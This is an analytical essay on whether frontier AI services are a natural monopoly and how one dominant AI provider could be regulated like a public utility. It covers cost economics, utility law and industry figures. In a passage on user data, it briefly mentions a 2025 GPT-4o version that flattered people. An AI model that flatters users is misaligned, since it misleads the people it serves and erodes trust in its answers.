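# Governing a single dominant AI provider as a regulated natural monopoly

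## What a natural monopoly is and how the law has governed one

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more firms. Water mains and local electricity wires are the usual examples. A second set of pipes under the same street would roughly double the cost of the network and deliver no more water. American governments have often governed such markets through public utility regulation, in which they let one supplier keep its dominant position and, in return, control its prices, service quality and treatment of customers.

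Some economists and lawyers now argue that frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, also tend towards natural monopoly and should be supervised similarly. No firm has such a monopoly in 2026, as OpenAI, Anthropic and others sell rival models. A single provider, meaning one firm that supplies nearly all advanced AI services in a country or the world, is hypothetical. Whether the public could hold such a firm to account depends partly on what the economics of natural monopoly justifies and what the law has required of monopolists.

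### The cost test

A hypothetical town waterworks has a fixed cost of $9 million a year for its reservoir, treatment plant and mains, which it must pay even if nobody uses any water. Its marginal cost, the cost of treating and pumping one more cubic metre, is 50 cents. If the town uses 10 million cubic metres a year, the total cost is $14 million, so the average cost is $1.40 per cubic metre.

Now suppose that two companies share the town, each with its own reservoir and mains. Together they pay the $9 million twice, so the same water costs $23 million, or $2.30 per cubic metre. Economists call the underlying condition subadditivity. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q in one firm, then costs are subadditive at Q when

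C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for every way of dividing Q into two smaller quantities q₁ and q₂, and likewise for divisions among three or more firms. In the town, C(10) is 14, and any division between two companies costs 23.

Falling average cost is the common sign of a natural monopoly, but a market can be one even when average cost is rising. If the town grows and needs 12 million cubic metres, and the last 2 million must come from a distant well at $1.50 each, total cost rises to $17 million and average cost to about $1.42. One firm is still far cheaper than two, since a second company would have to build a second network. Whether a market is a natural monopoly also depends on the level of demand and the technology, and both change.

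Electricity shows how much the costs behind a natural monopoly can change. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* cites a study of American retail rates from 2019 to 2024 in which North Dakota had both the fastest growth in demand and the steepest fall in prices. The state had spare grid capacity from earlier oil booms, so new customers cost less to serve than the average and lowered everyone's rate. Most grids now have little spare capacity at peak times, and the price of wires and cables has risen 152 percent since the start of 2019, so nearly every new megawatt costs more than the average. Power stations have also been getting smaller for decades, and in some states their owners compete to sell electricity while the wires remain under price control. A natural monopoly may therefore cover only part of an industry.

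### Why two networks fail and one overcharges

Once both water companies have laid their pipes, either one gains by winning a customer at any price above 50 cents. Competition therefore pushes the price towards the marginal cost of 50 cents. At that price, a company recovers its pumping bill but none of its $9 million, so one or both go bankrupt, or they merge.

An unregulated sole owner has the opposite incentive. Suppose that each 10-cent rise in price, starting from $1.40, cuts the town's consumption by 250,000 cubic metres. The owner's most profitable price is then $2.95, at which it sells about 6.1 million cubic metres for a profit of roughly $6 million a year. Part of the harm is a transfer from customers to the owner. The rest is waste, because the town gives up nearly 4 million cubic metres that people valued at more than $1.40 each and that would have cost 50 cents each to supply.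 A second network could not last, because even at $2.95 the town pays only about $15 million above the cost of pumping, and two networks have fixed costs of $18 million.

Nineteenth-century railways largely followed this course. McNish's *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, a history of the concept, recounts how American and British governments chartered duplicate lines and encouraged them to compete. The companies overbuilt and fought price wars, which ended in bankruptcies, mergers or cartels, and passengers and shippers faced monopoly prices anyway. Charles Francis Adams Jr., a journalist who became a railway regulator, concluded by 1870 that "competition and the cheapest possible transportation are wholly incompatible." By 1894 the economist Richard Ely had listed railways, telegraphs, telephones, canals, gasworks and streetcar lines as businesses in which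 any competition was temporary.

This reasoning applies to too many industries. Factories also have large fixed costs, and by the 1910s and 1920s economists had noticed that most of modern industry seemed to qualify as a natural monopoly. In the 1930s, Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson explained how such firms could still compete. Firms that sell somewhat different products can charge more than marginal cost, and so pay for their factories, while close substitutes limit their prices. A waterworks can't do this because one company's water is much like another's.

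McNish therefore wants a stricter test with five conditions. Economies of scale or network effects (a service's gain in value as more people use it) must not run out. Products must differ little between suppliers. The monopoly part must be separable from the competitive business around it, the apparent monopoly must have lasted a long time, and regulation must serve a substantial public purpose. He would apply the test to a particular asset or service, never to a whole company. He points out that almost all software would pass the older cost test, though most software markets support workable competition. This weakens any argument that infers a monopoly directly from the high cost of training an AI model, an inference that remains disputed.

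### The regulatory bargain

Americans responded to the railways and the industrial trusts that followed them in two opposing ways. Some wanted to restore competition by forbidding the conduct big firms used to crush rivals, and Congress wrote this approach, known as antitrust, into the Sherman Act of 1890. Others wanted to accept big firms for their efficiency and have the government control them. In the 1912 presidential election, Theodore Roosevelt campaigned for control of large combinations throughout the economy, while Woodrow Wilson, who won, campaigned for restoring competition. The idea of natural monopoly allowed a compromise, with competition as the general rule and regulated monopoly for a few exceptional industries.

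In those industries the law settled into something like a bargain. The firm gets an exclusive territory, or at least protection from new entrants. This can be a strong privilege: American Affairs notes that in a majority of states, local power monopolies still make it unlawful for AI companies to furnish their own electricity supply. In exchange the firm accepts several burdens:

- **Controlled prices.** A public commission decides what the firm may charge. In the simplest method it adds up the firm's allowable costs, including a return on capital, and divides by the volume of sales, which for the waterworks gives $1.40.
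- **A duty to serve.** The firm must supply everyone who asks and pays, on reasonable terms, and may not favour one customer over another in a similar position.
- **Service standards.** The commission can set requirements for safety and reliability, so that the firm cannot quietly save money by letting the service decay.
- **Open proceedings.** The firm files its prices publicly and defends changes to them at hearings, where customers can object. Courts can review the result.

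The bargain took shape piecemeal. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld a state law capping grain warehouse charges, which the operators of a Chicago warehouse had challenged. The Court held that the public could control property "affected with a public interest," a phrase it took from a seventeenth-century English judge, in a way that it could not control ordinary business. For about sixty years afterwards, judges had to decide which trades the phrase covered. McNish finds that they never explained it satisfactorily, and the economic theory of natural monopoly, which spread a decade or two after *Munn*, appealed partly because it seemed to supply the missing explanation.

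State legislatures meanwhile created agencies to oversee railways and utilities. In 1869 Massachusetts set up a railway commission, with Adams as a member. It could investigate and publish its findings but had no general power to set rates. Illinois and other Midwestern states gave their officials power to fix maximum charges. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin extended commission control to gas and electricity, and most states followed over the next decade or so.

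The Communications Act of 1934 applied the model to interstate telephone and telegraph service. It created the Federal Communications Commission and required carriers to provide service on reasonable request, charge "just and reasonable" rates, avoid unreasonable discrimination and publish their prices. Customers could bring complaints and recover damages. The Bell System already dominated American telephone service, but the act did not name a monopolist. The act also required carriers to obtain a certificate from the commission before building a new line, which gave the commission authority over entry as well as prices.

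### Natural monopoly as one ground among several

The law has treated many businesses besides water and power as public utilities. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026), a primer by a law professor at Vanderbilt, lists railways, shipping, buses, trucking, airlines, pipelines, the post, broadcasting and banking among the core sectors. At various times the law also covered wharves, slaughterhouses, property insurance and blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers chose these businesses by analogy, without a checklist, and the businesses share what Sitaraman calls a family resemblance. Most are services that many other activities depend on, and in most of them something weakens competition.

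Natural monopoly is one such weakness, and Sitaraman extends it to natural oligopoly, where a few firms can efficiently supply the whole market. Network effects are another. A firm may also have a monopoly in practice over particular customers, because it is the only seller at the point of sale or because switching is expensive. Some services, such as postal systems that operate across borders, have to connect with each other to work.

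The goals have been just as mixed. Sitaraman puts them in three groups. Industrial policy includes building a network across a whole territory, keeping it reliable and preventing ruinous competition. Fair commercial practice means preventing high prices, poor service and favouritism, including abuses by one business against another. The social goals include universal access, economic development and protecting democracy from oligarchy. Regulation of this kind restrains firms, but they sometimes profit from it. Sitaraman thinks the mixture of goals explains why some people describe the field as a weapon against monopoly and others as a product of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firm it regulates instead of the public.

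McNish and Sitaraman disagree about how much the cost test should matter. McNish wants to use an updated version of it to decide which assets deserve special regulation, while Sitaraman treats it as one consideration among several. Sitaraman seems right about duties such as equal treatment, which can rest on any of Sitaraman's grounds and which the law has imposed on banks and trucking companies that had plenty of rivals. McNish seems right about protecting one firm from competition, which needs a stronger reason, and subadditivity is the best one available. Federal regulators restricted entry into trucking and air travel for decades without much evidence of natural monopoly, and Congress removed most of those limits between 1978 and 1980. So an AI company might well deserve a utility's obligations but not its protection from competition.

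### Which part of the AI industry

"AI" is too broad a category for a cost test. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers, each dependent on those below it.

| Layer | What it supplies | Example from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that do the computation | Nvidia designs them and TSMC makes them |
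| Cloud | Data centres that rent out computing power | Microsoft Azure |
| Models | Trained systems that turn an input into an answer | GPT-4 |
| Applications | Products that people use directly | ChatGPT itself |

A few firms dominate chips, and three (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate cloud computing. New applications appear constantly. The model layer lies between this infrastructure and the applications, and includes the data, the trained model and the means of access to it. Developers can download some models and run them on hardware of their choice, but they can use a proprietary model only through its owner's interface, where the owner sets the price and terms.

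The case for a single regulated provider concerns frontier models and the service of running them for customers. A monopoly here would not require a monopoly of chips, and thousands of firms could still build applications on top. Those firms would all depend on one supplier, much as farmers and merchants once depended on a railway. Narechania and Sitaraman, however, describe the danger as an oligopoly, and most of the tools they recommend are meant to allow more competition.

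### What people mean when they call AI a utility

The word "utility" has become popular in arguments about AI, but the people who use it want very different things. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that "we see a future where intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water," which people would buy "on a meter." Supercar Blondie's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI will be sold by companies* quotes him more fully, including his expectation that "every other model provider" will also sell tokens, the small units of text by which AI firms measure use. He was describing a way of charging, which doesn't imply a monopoly or a price commission. In September he made a different comparison to electricity, telling representatives of the G20 economies that a country could no more refuse AI than it could have refused electric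 power a century ago, according to IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026).

On the left, calling AI a utility does mean regulating it. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compared AI models with electric infrastructure and called for utility regulation and a public jobs programme for displaced workers. Its reasons included safety risks, such as the risk that models could help novices create biological threats. The Ash Center at Harvard proposes combining "public utility-style regulation" that fosters competition with publicly owned computing, data and models, so that government would not depend on a few private suppliers.

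Others have state ownership in mind. In *Will AI become a public utility?* (The Sun Daily, 2026), the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan used "quasi-utilities" for companies in which the state holds shares. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take 50 percent stakes in the big AI firms, and President Trump had shown interest in a voluntary version. But a shareholder has different powers from a regulator, and a government that collects half the profits has a reason to tolerate high prices.

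### What accountability requires

Customers of a single provider cannot punish bad service by going elsewhere, as they could with an ordinary firm, so other people need the power to hold it accountable. For a regulated monopoly, accountability means disclosing what it has done, justifying its decisions, facing sanctions when the justification fails, and correcting its errors.

Suppose a single AI provider wrongly cuts off a hospital. Disclosure means the hospital and the regulator can learn what happened and which rule the provider applied. Justification means the provider must defend the decision before someone with authority to reject its reasons. A sanction has to be severe enough to change the provider's behaviour, and a small fine on a very large company might not be. Correction means restoring the service, compensating the hospital where due, and fixing the rule or system that caused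 the mistake.

The old commissions differed in how many of these powers they had. The Massachusetts board could expose a railway's conduct and press it for reasons, but beyond that it relied largely on public opinion. The Federal Communications Commission could also reject a rate and award damages to a customer. Public ownership does not automatically provide all four powers. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a nationalised AI industry. A state-owned provider that hid its records from the hospital would be no more accountable than a private one.

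## Whether AI services are a natural monopoly

A government that protected one AI provider from competition would need good evidence that a single firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. For frontier models the evidence is mixed. One firm could avoid repeating a great deal of expensive research, so the market passes the same basic cost test that the waterworks passed. But rival AI companies have so far earned enough to stay in business, customers see differences between their products, and the leading company has changed several times. Scholars disagree mainly about whether these conditions will last.

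### The case from falling average cost

The argument that AI services are a natural monopoly predates ChatGPT. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) reasoned that a developer spends heavily to train a system and little to answer each query, so its average cost per query falls as use grows. He concluded that such applications "seem computationally subadditive." He also argued that the first product on the market has a data advantage, because it learns from real customers before any competitor can, which improves it and attracts more customers. He limited the claim to some applications, chiefly those with very high development and computing costs and strong network effects, and conceded that software was cheap to develop compared with a power plant and a grid, so duplicating it wasted less.

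Rising costs have since weakened that concession. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) applied the argument to large models that developers can adapt to many uses, including today's frontier models. Training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, while each answer cost very little. They also pointed to economies of scope, the savings from making several products together. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice, so a firm selling one of these services can add another for little more than the cost of adapting its model. On costs alone, they thought a single producer would be efficient, though it would gain considerable market power. They suggested utility-style regulation for the most advanced models and expected intense competition among the rest.

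A year later the same economists put more weight on how fast costs were growing. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, reported that developers had roughly quadrupled the computing power in frontier models each year for fifteen years, and roughly tripled their spending on it. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples every year and the market grows more slowly, fewer and fewer firms can afford to compete. But the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether it or the cost would grow faster.

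Figures published in 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, allow a partial test of whether costs are already forcing firms out of the market. The company filed its accounts with the American securities regulator before offering shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), compute and infrastructure expense was almost four times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Revenue was fourteen times as high, at $16.3 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that revenue rose 47 percent over the previous quarter while operating expenses rose 65 percent. Without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, expenses rose about as fast as revenue. This one firm's revenue therefore grew faster than its costs for a year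 and then about as fast, which gives little support to the idea that costs are forcing firms out.

RAND, an American policy research institute, also assessed the market in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024). The main reply to this literature is *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), by Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor. They object that all these studies came before two important changes: developers turned to a different training method, and cheap open-weight models close to the frontier became available. They also think the fixed costs are smaller than they look.

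### How much a second provider would duplicate

Suppose that supplying a quantity Q of AI services costs

C(Q) = F + cQ

where F is the cost of research and training, and c is the cost of running the model for one unit of use. If two firms divide the same use between them, they spend

(F + cq₁) + (F + cq₂) = 2F + cQ

which is more than one firm would spend by exactly F. This holds for any F above zero, so a video game passes the test as easily as a power grid. What matters is how large F is beside the total.

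Goldstein and Salib argue that the added cost of a second provider is small. They compare a training cost of about $1 billion for GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion a year for inference, and note that OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. At those costs, one firm would spend $6 billion and two firms sharing the same demand would spend $7 billion, a rise of 17 percent. If training cost $5 billion instead, a second firm would raise the total from $10 billion to $15 billion, or 50 percent.

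Anthropic's spending is closer to the more expensive case. Epoch AI, a research group, put the company's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research and development took most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, while serving customers took less than a third.

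| Figures used | Research and training ($ billion) | Inference ($ billion) | Extra cost of a second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib's illustration | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| The same with dearer training | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than 4.4 | less than 3.0 | more than 50% |

The gap arises largely because Goldstein and Salib count a single training run. Korinek and Vipra point out that published cost estimates usually cover only the final run and leave out the trial runs before it. A lab and its competitors each also have to pay for their own failed experiments and work on their next models.

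The percentages for Anthropic probably overstate the waste, though. They are based on the assumption that a second lab would repeat the first lab's research exactly, but labs try different things and learn from each other's published results. Rivalry also drives some of the spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer on AI, finds that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A single provider would have less reason to hurry, and would save money partly by making slower progress.

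A large duplicated cost also does less harm if customers willingly cover it. Two water companies could not survive in the hypothetical town because even the monopoly price would not have paid for two networks. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its computing cost of serving customers by more than $13 billion. Research, salaries and other expenses were slightly more than that, leaving an operating loss of $693 million, according to EconoTimes. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates a profit of $1.6 billion after excluding share-based pay and other non-cash charges. So a company with several strong rivals was roughly covering its full costs, which competing railways often failed to do.

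By 2026, Anthropic's prices were well above the cost of running its models. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra had described leading labs whose prices barely covered that cost, as two water companies' prices would in a price war. Epoch AI's figures put inference at about 60 cents of each dollar Anthropic earned in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it was less than 19 cents. The two estimates may not count the same things, but the drop is too large to be explained by that alone. Either customers now see real differences between models, or a handful of firms have stopped competing so hard on price. Both would allow several firms to survive, but customers would be much worse off under the second.

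### Scarce chips and power

The formula assumes that each extra unit of use costs the same, but chips and electricity are scarce. Goldstein and Salib use the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. Once demand exceeds the factory's capacity, a second firm may be able to build another factory more cheaply than the first firm can. The comparison fits AI badly because a firm that already has a model can copy it into a new data centre at almost no cost, while a newcomer has to pay for both the data centre and a model.

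Rising costs can still break subadditivity if they rise with the size of the firm. Add a term for this:

C(Q) = F + cQ + dQ²

Suppose a single firm serving the whole market would spend F + cQ + dQ², where F is the cost of research, Q is the number of units the market uses, and c and d determine how other costs rise with output. Two firms of equal size would together spend 2F + cQ + dQ²/2, so one firm is cheaper only if F is greater than dQ²/2. For example, if research costs $5 billion, the market uses ten units, c is $0.5 billion and d is $0.12 billion, one firm spends $22 billion. Two firms spend $21 billion in total, even though each pays for its own research.

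For subadditivity to fail, meaning that one firm no longer serves the market at lower cost than several, the firm's own growth has to raise its costs, for instance because it has used up the best sites for power or has become too big to manage well. A worldwide chip shortage does not meet this condition. If the whole industry's demand raises the price of a chip, the price is the same whether one lab buys ten million chips or two labs buy five million each, so splitting the market saves nothing. One large buyer might even negotiate a discount, though its bargaining power would be limited, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI together had only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

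In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic needed more computing power than its long-term contracts supplied and bought the rest at short notice. Nolan quotes the company as saying that this "currently costs significantly more." A rival with idle capacity under a long contract could have served Anthropic's newest customers for less. Anthropic expects cheaper long-term capacity to replace these purchases, so the episode is weak evidence about long-run costs.

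The long contracts create a different danger, that a price war could end in monopoly even if several firms had once been viable. Anthropic has committed itself to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Tully examined contracts worth $630 billion and found that the company cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value. Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave whenever they like. The spending commitments do not make the industry more subadditive, since two firms could each rent half the capacity, but they put a lab in a similar position to a railway that has already laid its track. If demand disappoints, a lab with an idle data centre gains from selling at any price above the cost of electricity, and the resulting price war could end in bankruptcies and mergers. Korinek and Vipra describe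 the same course in the digital platforms of the 2000s, where many firms entered and lost money for years, leaving one or a few survivors with high profits.

### How soon rivals catch up

A duplicated cost also matters less if it shrinks quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. Goldstein and Salib apply the same rate to nineteenth-century railways. If the price of laying track had fallen that fast, the first line's owner could have charged monopoly prices for only a few years before a competitor built a second line for very little.

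They also rely on a regularity called a scaling law. A model's errors fall as a power of the computing used to train it, roughly

error = k × (computing)⁻ᵃ

where a is a small number. If a is 0.05, for example, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power makes only about 12 percent more errors. So a lab can spend far less than the leader and come quite close. The average error is an imperfect guide to usefulness, however. A long programming job can fail because of one mistake, so a slightly better model may finish many tasks that a slightly worse one cannot.

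Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which was considerably better than GPT-4, and put the cost of training it at just over $5 million. Critics replied that this left out the research needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib accept this but say that OpenAI's figure left out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. Their argument holds only as long as someone publishes the method, and Vipra and Korinek observed in 2023 that OpenAI and Google were keeping more of their technical details secret.

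DeepSeek and several other developers release open-weight models, which customers can run on any suitable hardware without paying for the model itself. Goldstein and Salib estimate that the best open-weight models are six months behind the frontier. In late 2026 the best ones are Chinese and still trail the leaders by some months. Their supply also depends on business decisions that could change, since a developer that catches up may prefer to charge. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave its Llama models away partly because it earned its money from advertising, and partly because it had started late and could not yet sell a model as good as its rivals'.

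Paying customers seem to value those months highly. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year while free models of recent quality were available to everyone. The number of businesses paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 at the end of September 2025 to 11,900, according to Tully. Goldstein and Salib are probably right that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for what open-weight models cannot yet do, but that work is evidently worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic does face some price pressure. It told investors that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or less than 4 percent of the third-quarter total.

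### Users' data

Narechania's other argument concerned data, and the two sides now disagree less about it. Korinek and Vipra say that ChatGPT's users gain little when someone else joins, whereas each new member of a social network makes it more useful to the others. Conversations with users provide training data, but Korinek and Vipra do not regard it as the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour firms that are behind. If a model learns far more from its first million conversations than from its tenth million, a firm that is behind gains more from each new customer than the leader does.

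Goldstein and Salib go further and call user data nearly irrelevant under reinforcement learning, the method that now drives much of AI progress. Engineers give a model many hard problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at each one, and the training process strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. Progress depends on good problems and good simulated settings, which a lab can build without customers. Too much attention to users can even do damage. In April 2025 OpenAI had trouble with a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, which Goldstein and Salib take as a sign of too much training on users' preferences.

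They concede that customers might matter again for jobs that are hard to simulate. Their example is a model that learns an electrician's work by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. A firm with millions of business customers would have more chances to learn from real work like this, though it might have to pay for them.

But reinforcement learning does not remove the advantage of size. Developers must pay for practice problems, simulated settings and millions of attempts before they serve any customers, so these add to fixed costs, F. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that generating data artificially saves on collecting it but requires more computing power, which makes computing a higher barrier to entry. Reinforcement learning has therefore weakened the argument that data makes AI services a natural monopoly, but it has probably strengthened the argument that fixed costs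 do.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra describe another route to dominance, which they call an "intelligence feedback loop." Models now do much of the programming in AI labs. A lab with a better internal model can build its next model sooner, which gives it an even better tool for building the one after that. If progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader moves further ahead. At the extreme, a model could improve itself without human help and leave every competitor behind.

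The first steps of such a loop are visible. In 2024 Google announced that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code, as Korinek and Vipra note. By 2026 Anthropic's business plan centered on building AI that improves AI, according to Mowshowitz. Neither fact shows how much AI has sped up research, since writing code is only part of the work and the plan could fail.

Whether faster research leads to monopoly depends on how much rivals also speed up. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another. If both double their pace, the follower reaches the leader's present level in six weeks, so the lead in time halves. If only the leader doubles its pace, in a year it makes two years of progress to the follower's one, and its lead grows from three months to fifteen, measured at the old pace.

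So far rivals seem to be keeping up. Anthropic had staked its business on the loop, yet Mowshowitz judges that it struggled in the third quarter of 2026, when customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI released an impressive one. Anthropic's warning to investors also implies that it expects other labs to use AI in the same way. When a lab sells its best model, its rivals' engineers can often use it too. The loop would favour one firm much more if that firm kept its strongest models to itself, which is why Korinek and Vipra suggest ensuring that outsiders get access to them quickly.

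Faster research could also make open-weight models poorer substitutes for frontier models, even if they stay the same number of months behind. When progress doubles in speed, a model six months behind the frontier is as far behind in ability as a model a year behind used to be.

### McNish's five conditions

A cost formula for natural monopoly fits almost any software, so McNish designed a test that requires all five of its conditions to be met. He does not apply the test to AI models, but on the evidence of 2026, frontier models would fail it.

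| Condition | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Economies of scale or network effects do not run out | Probably met, since research costs the same however many people use the model |
| Products differ little | Doubtful |
| The monopoly part is separable from the rest | Unclear |
| The apparent monopoly has lasted a long time | Not met |
| Regulation serves a substantial public purpose | Probably met, given how many activities may come to depend on AI |

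How much the products differ depends on the measure. Korinek and Vipra report that in November 2024, people comparing answers without regard to brand would have preferred ChatGPT to Claude only about 58 percent of the time, which makes the two close substitutes. Goldstein and Salib reply that such averages hide differences that matter to particular customers. One model may be better at mathematics and another at code, and some people find one less annoying to talk to, so customers may pay for both. McNish calls this multihoming and counts it as a remedy for network effects.

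A single provider could also offer some variety, though, by adapting one underlying model into a dozen versions with different manners and specialities, much as a car maker sells several cars built on one chassis. Differences of tone are therefore a weak argument against a monopoly. One firm would find it harder to reproduce the differences in how labs do their research, because it would have to fund approaches that its own managers think are mistaken.

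McNish uses Google to illustrate separability. He thinks an index of the web might be a natural monopoly while the search engine built on it is not, so the law could make Google share the index and let others compete in search. In AI, the equivalent would be a regulated utility that trains one large model and sells access to it, with other firms building products on top. Labs already sell access to their models, so the technical division exists. But a lab also uses its model to do research, and learns from its products what to improve. If this feedback is strong, splitting the lab could damage the part the public most wants to keep.

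McNish thinks economic efficiency alone will almost never justify regulation of this kind, so the public purpose has to be more than cheaper service. He asks governments to watch an industry for some time before they act, because fears of monopoly often prove wrong. For example, Microsoft's hold on operating systems looked permanent in the late 1990s but weakened over the next decade. While McNish's article was in press, AI products changed the internet search market he was writing about.

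### Serial monopoly

Economists sometimes use the term serial monopoly for a market in which one firm dominates for a while, until another with a better product takes its place. Such a market looks like a monopoly at any moment but competitive over ten years. Goldstein and Salib mention Myspace, a social network that collapsed soon after Facebook arrived. Each leader can charge high prices for a time, and the hope of becoming the next leader gives newcomers a reason to invest.

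The AI market of 2023 fitted this description fairly well. GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. In an earlier draft of their 2024 paper, Korinek and Vipra put OpenAI's share of generative AI spending at the end of 2023 at 39 percent. Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, had another 30 percent, and Google had 7 percent. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models better than the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding.

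No firm has since held a comparable lead for long. Goldstein and Salib count four companies with a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the past two or three years. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, and Anthropic about $4.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion, more than OpenAI had in all of 2025. The market is closer to an oligopoly with a changing leader than to a series of monopolies.

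The turnover could stop. Korinek and Vipra expect users' habits to protect a dominant firm, although Anthropic's rapid growth suggests that businesses will adopt a new supplier when they see a reason to. Entry has also become more expensive since xAI's quick rise. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says that the largest labs are planning infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits, but that financing is unlikely to be their first constraint. A newcomer would have to persuade investors to fund something similar before it had any customers.

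A utility commission's usual tools, such as an exclusive territory and prices based on the firm's past investment, suit a company that will still be dominant in twenty years. In a serial monopoly, where one temporary leader replaces another, these tools could make the current leader's position permanent. If the American government had declared OpenAI a natural monopoly at the end of 2023 and restricted entry, it could have justified the decision with OpenAI's high market shares, but it would have shut out the competitors that overtook GPT-4 within a year.

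## Controlling prices and profits

Suppose that one AI provider supplies nearly the whole market, and a public commission must decide what it may charge. American commissions have mostly set prices by adding up a utility's costs. In the 1980s, British regulators turned to price caps, which limit a firm's prices for several years and let it keep what it saves by cutting costs. Both methods require estimates of the firm's costs, and several of these costs would be unusually hard to estimate for an AI provider.

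### A rate case

The proceeding in which an American commission sets a utility's prices is a rate case. The utility usually starts it by claiming that its present prices earn too little, though customers can also complain that they earn too much. The commission chooses a test year, either a recent one or a forecast. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Revenue Requirement*, a guide for the public, says that it typically uses the first calendar year in which the new prices will apply. For that year the commission calculates the revenue requirement, the total that customers must pay:

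R = E + d + rB

E is operating expenses and taxes, and d is depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete. B is the rate base, the capital investment, minus past depreciation, on which the firm may earn a return. The allowed rate of return is r.

The hypothetical waterworks charged $1.40 per cubic metre to cover costs of $14 million a year. Suppose $8 million of this is for staff, upkeep, taxes and pumping, and $2 million is depreciation. The reservoir and mains have a remaining value of $50 million, on which the commission allows a return of 8 percent, or $4 million.

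The commission can challenge each of these numbers. It can refuse to let the company charge customers for imprudent expenses. It can also exclude from the rate base any asset that is not "used and useful", a rule set out in the Wyoming Legislature's *Regulated Utility Annual Revenue Requirements (RR)* (2023). In *Rate of Return*, Jamison, an economist at the University of Florida, gives the example of a company that runs too many power lines to one neighbourhood. All the lines carry electricity, but customers don't have to pay for the ones they don't need.

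The allowed return is an average of the interest on the firm's debt and the return its shareholders need, called the return on equity. Interest is easy to check, but the return on equity is a matter of opinion, and utilities ask for more than regulators approve. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) examined American gas and electricity rate cases from 1980 to 2022 and found that electric utilities asked for an average return on equity of 13.2 percent, while commissions approved 12.3 percent.

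### What investors are owed

A commission cannot choose the lowest price that keeps the service running, because the Constitution protects private property, and a very low price can amount to taking it. The main limit comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944). Hope sold West Virginia gas to distributors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. After Cleveland and Akron complained about its prices, the Federal Power Commission ordered it to cut them by at least $3.6 million a year. Hope wanted an 8 percent return on a rate base of $66 million, which was based on what its property would cost to rebuild. The commission allowed a 6.5 percent return, or about $2.2 million a year, on a rate base of $33.7 million, which was based on what Hope had actually spent.

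The Court upheld the order. It judged the order by its outcome, without choosing between the two ways of valuing property: "It is not theory but the impact of the rate order which counts." It said investors should have the chance to earn what they could in other businesses with "corresponding risks", and the firm should be able to maintain its credit and raise new capital. Anyone challenging a commission's order must show convincingly that its consequences are unreasonable.

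This gives a commission a lot of freedom in regulating an AI provider. For instance, it could ignore the company's stock market value. The Court explained that a firm's value depends on the prices people expect it to charge, so basing prices on that value would be circular.

The appropriate return would be harder to settle. On a rate base of $100 billion, each percentage point of return costs customers $1 billion a year. Investors in an AI lab take large risks and expect large rewards, but investing in a protected monopoly is much safer. The commission in *Hope* allowed a modest return partly because the company had established markets and had already earned back its investment nearly seven times.

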